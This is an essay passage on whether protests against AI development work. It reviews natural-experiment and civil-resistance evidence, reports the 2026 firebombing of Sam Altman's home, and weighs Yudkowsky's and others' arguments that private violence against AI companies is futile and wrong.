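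Researchers can sometimes use rainfall to estimate whether protests change elections, which experiments and surveys of attitudes can't show. Rain keeps protesters at home but is unrelated to local politics, so researchers can compare places where it rained on the day of a protest with similar places where it didn't. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) did this for the conservative Tea Party rallies of April 2009 and estimated that each additional protester led to seven to fourteen more Republican votes in the 2010 congressional elections.

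Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s. In counties near non-violent protests, the Democrats' share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Wasow used rainfall to isolate the effect of the violent protests of April 1968 and estimated that they moved white voters towards the Republicans, the party less sympathetic to the protesters' cause, by 1.5 to 7.9 points. That shift was probably enough to decide that year's election.

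Michael Dickens reviewed research on protests and gave his conclusions in a comment on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky 2026). He was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, and he gave a 40% chance that violent protests backfire. Another commenter objected that journals may be reluctant to publish a paper showing that violence works, and that successful violent groups can frighten people out of calling them violent. These objections are reasons to be less certain about the published results, but they aren't evidence that violence works.

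Natural experiments are better evidence about AI protests than attitude surveys are, because they measure what voters did. But the Tea Party had hundreds of thousands of protesters and a major party ready to adopt its demands. AI protests have drawn far fewer people, and neither major American party has taken up a ban on superintelligence. If the effect depends on a party being ready to benefit, the Tea Party figure of seven to fourteen votes per protester won't apply to AI protests.

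In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. About 53% of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. This doesn't prove that non-violence caused the difference, since campaigns may turn to violence when they face especially brutal governments. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to account for such differences, but they couldn't fully rule out their influence because tactics can't be assigned at random.

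Their explanation may apply to AI better than their percentages do. Non-violent campaigns attract more people, including those who would never fight, and make it easier for police, soldiers and officials to change sides. Employees of AI companies could change sides too, as Jacob Coxon did by resigning from Anthropic. People are less likely to join critics whose supporters have threatened their workplace.

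The scale is very different, however. Chenoweth later observed that almost no campaign in the data had failed once at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak, which would be about 12 million people in the United States. A national government could also grant what most of these campaigns wanted, whereas an international ban needs agreement between rival governments, and American protests can't put much direct pressure on China.

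### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to an outside gate. Nobody was hurt. Within an hour, a man went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama and say they found a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives, as Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*. He also faced state charges, including arson.

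PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum over about two years. PauseAI said none contained an explicit call to violence, though it had flagged one as ambiguous. Stop AI said he had joined its forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting there after the group gave "a firm 'yes'".

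An earlier alarm came in November 2025, when OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place after callers told the police that Kirchner, Stop AI's co-founder, had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and kill people. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another leader of the group during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence, and had then disappeared. Stop AI says it had removed him and remains committed to non-violence.

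Some critics blame the violence on people who warn of extinction. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious people even if it never calls for violence. This is plausible, especially given the document that police found. But two cases can't show how often it happens, and Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) points out that much broader anger about jobs and the environment had been building for years. If frightening forecasts do contribute to violence, AI executives share some of the blame. Kaufmyn explained the blockade partly by citing Altman's statement that the worst case was "lights out for all of us".

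Even if Weiss-Blatt is right, the warnings could still be true and worth giving. Someone who warns that a dam is about to burst may provoke an attack on its owner, but the dam may still burst. Weiss-Blatt's concern is a reason for campaigners to speak carefully, for instance by not portraying individual executives as the cause of everyone's death.

They can also give frightened people something useful to do. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thinks the attack made non-violent organising more important for this reason. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, says the Luddites, English textile workers who opposed new machinery, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. If he is right, dismissing everyone who fears AI could make attacks more likely.

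### Does a high p(doom) imply that violence is justified?

Other critics argue that anyone who really believed a few companies were about to kill everyone would logically think it right to stop them by force. They conclude that people who claim this belief but oppose violence must be insincere, and that sincere believers are dangerous. Some also treat this as a reason to reject the belief.

That last step is a mistake whatever one thinks of violence, because a belief can be true even if it has terrible consequences. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written after the attack, Yudkowsky mainly disputes the first step. He argues that violence by individuals can't prevent extinction, so believing in the danger gives nobody a reason to commit it. He gives the analogy of a parent whose child has terminal cancer. No level of certainty about the diagnosis would give the parent a reason to kill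 puppies, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer.

Yudkowsky argues that stopping any one company or researcher would be futile because AI development is a worldwide industry. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, others would buy its unneeded chips. Researchers are all working on the same problems, so if one didn't make the next discovery, another would a few months later. Yudkowsky thinks that shutting down 5% of AI research would only slightly delay everyone's death, whereas closing one coal-fired power station reduces emissions a little even if all the others stay open.

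He also argues that violence harms the cause by losing the sympathy of politicians and the public, which a movement needs to win a treaty. He adds that some people who favour faster AI development have taunted their opponents for not being violent, and infers that these people expect violence to help their own side. The taunts are weak evidence, since the people who write them may be wrong about the effects of violence or may not have thought about them. The aftermath of the attack is somewhat better evidence. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and had to spend time answering questions about the suspect. The damage wasn't overwhelming, though, since Sanders and Casar proposed their ban on superintelligence five months later.

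Finally, Yudkowsky distinguishes an attack from the force behind a law. He has said since 2023 that an international ban would ultimately rely on force. But lawful force is meant to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". People can learn what the law forbids and stay safe by obeying it, whereas nobody can know what will provoke a stranger with a petrol bomb. Under a ban, Altman would face the same rule as everybody else, and no force would be used against him if he didn't try to build superintelligence.

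### Objections to Yudkowsky's reply

One commenter thought the puppy example misrepresents how an attacker reasons. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, but Altman has some influence on AI development. An attacker might hope to gain time by removing him, or to frighten others out of the industry. A better comparison would be someone who attacked cigarette smokers to end cancer.

This objection shows that the analogy needs work, but the argument still holds. Any delay would be short, because the company would replace its leader and its rivals would carry on. Intimidation would have to deter developers in every country, including countries whose governments protect them. Attacks would also make companies more secretive and less willing to let in outside investigators, such as those who studied the Hugging Face attack. A backlash would raise the risk from AI if it made government action less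 likely.

Yudkowsky's claim that a delay would only postpone everyone's death depends on his pessimism about alignment. People who think research is making AI safer will value extra time more. But they also tend to think the risk is lower and that ordinary politics or company safety work can reduce it, so they have more to lose from a backlash. The argument from futility is strongest for the most pessimistic people, the same people critics accuse of having a reason for violence.

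Other commenters offered historical counterexamples. The American revolutionaries and the Bolsheviks used violence and won. Several members of the Weathermen, who bombed American government buildings in the 1970s, later had successful university careers. Another commenter replied that these careers are not evidence that the bombings advanced the group's aims. The Weathermen did not achieve their goal of overthrowing the American government.

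The revolutions are better examples, and they show that political violence sometimes succeeds. That is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that non-violent movements succeed more often, especially in states with functioning police. Revolutionaries also wanted to take over one country, which an army can do. Opponents of superintelligence need rival governments to agree on a ban and keep it for decades, and a violent movement in one country is unlikely to bring that about.

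A commenter also questioned the line between lawful and unlawful force. States can be arbitrary and cruel, and England's Parliament fought Charles I to defend rules it accused him of breaking. So force isn't legitimate just because a government uses it. We agree, but this supports better laws and more accountable governments, not attacks by individuals. A private attacker acts without publicly agreed rules, a court or a procedure for correcting mistakes.

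### If nobody can be sure what would work

Yudkowsky argues against violence on the grounds that it would fail, because he thinks this argument will persuade even readers who don't trust his side's morals. But the argument is only as reliable as the forecast that violence would fail. Someone desperate enough may always find a reason to think this time will be different, so it matters that other arguments against violence don't depend on a forecast.

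Most moral traditions forbid killing or maiming people to achieve a good result, even a very good one. They usually allow self-defence, but only against an immediate attack that the victim can't escape in any other way. An executive whose company might one day build something deadly isn't attacking anyone in that sense, particularly while the company's opponents can still use courts, legislatures and elections. Strict consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, don't accept such absolute rules, but many defend firm rules against violence because people are bad at predicting when an exception would do good.

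Suppose that private violence would prevent a disaster in only one of every 10,000 cases in which somebody considers it, and that people judge these cases correctly 99% of the time. They would probably recognise the one genuine case, but they would also mistake about 100 others for genuine ones. Somebody who concluded that violence was necessary would therefore have about a 1% chance of being right. These numbers are invented, and 99% accuracy is very generous given that informed people's estimates of p(doom) range from almost zero to almost 100%. Anyone who concludes that violence is necessary should take it as a sign that their reasoning has gone wrong.

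The risk that someone acts on a mistaken judgment grows with the number of people making it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act, even if everybody means well. If each person independently has a 0.5% chance of wrongly deciding to do something harmful, the chance that somebody does it is about 5% in a group of ten and over 99% in a group of a thousand. An almost entirely peaceful movement can therefore still produce an attacker, which is partly why Yudkowsky says its leaders can't be expected to prevent every attack.

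Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should give weight to what others in the group have decided. Someone who fears extinction and is considering violence can see that PauseAI, Stop AI and Yudkowsky share the fear and have all rejected violence. It is more likely that the lone dissenter is mistaken than that everyone else has missed something. The same reasoning applies more weakly to blockades, because people who share the fear disagree about them and a mistake does much less harm.

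AI companies face the curse too. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging that a superintelligence would be safe to build. If their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will go ahead, probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Unlike voluntary restraint, a law would bind all five.
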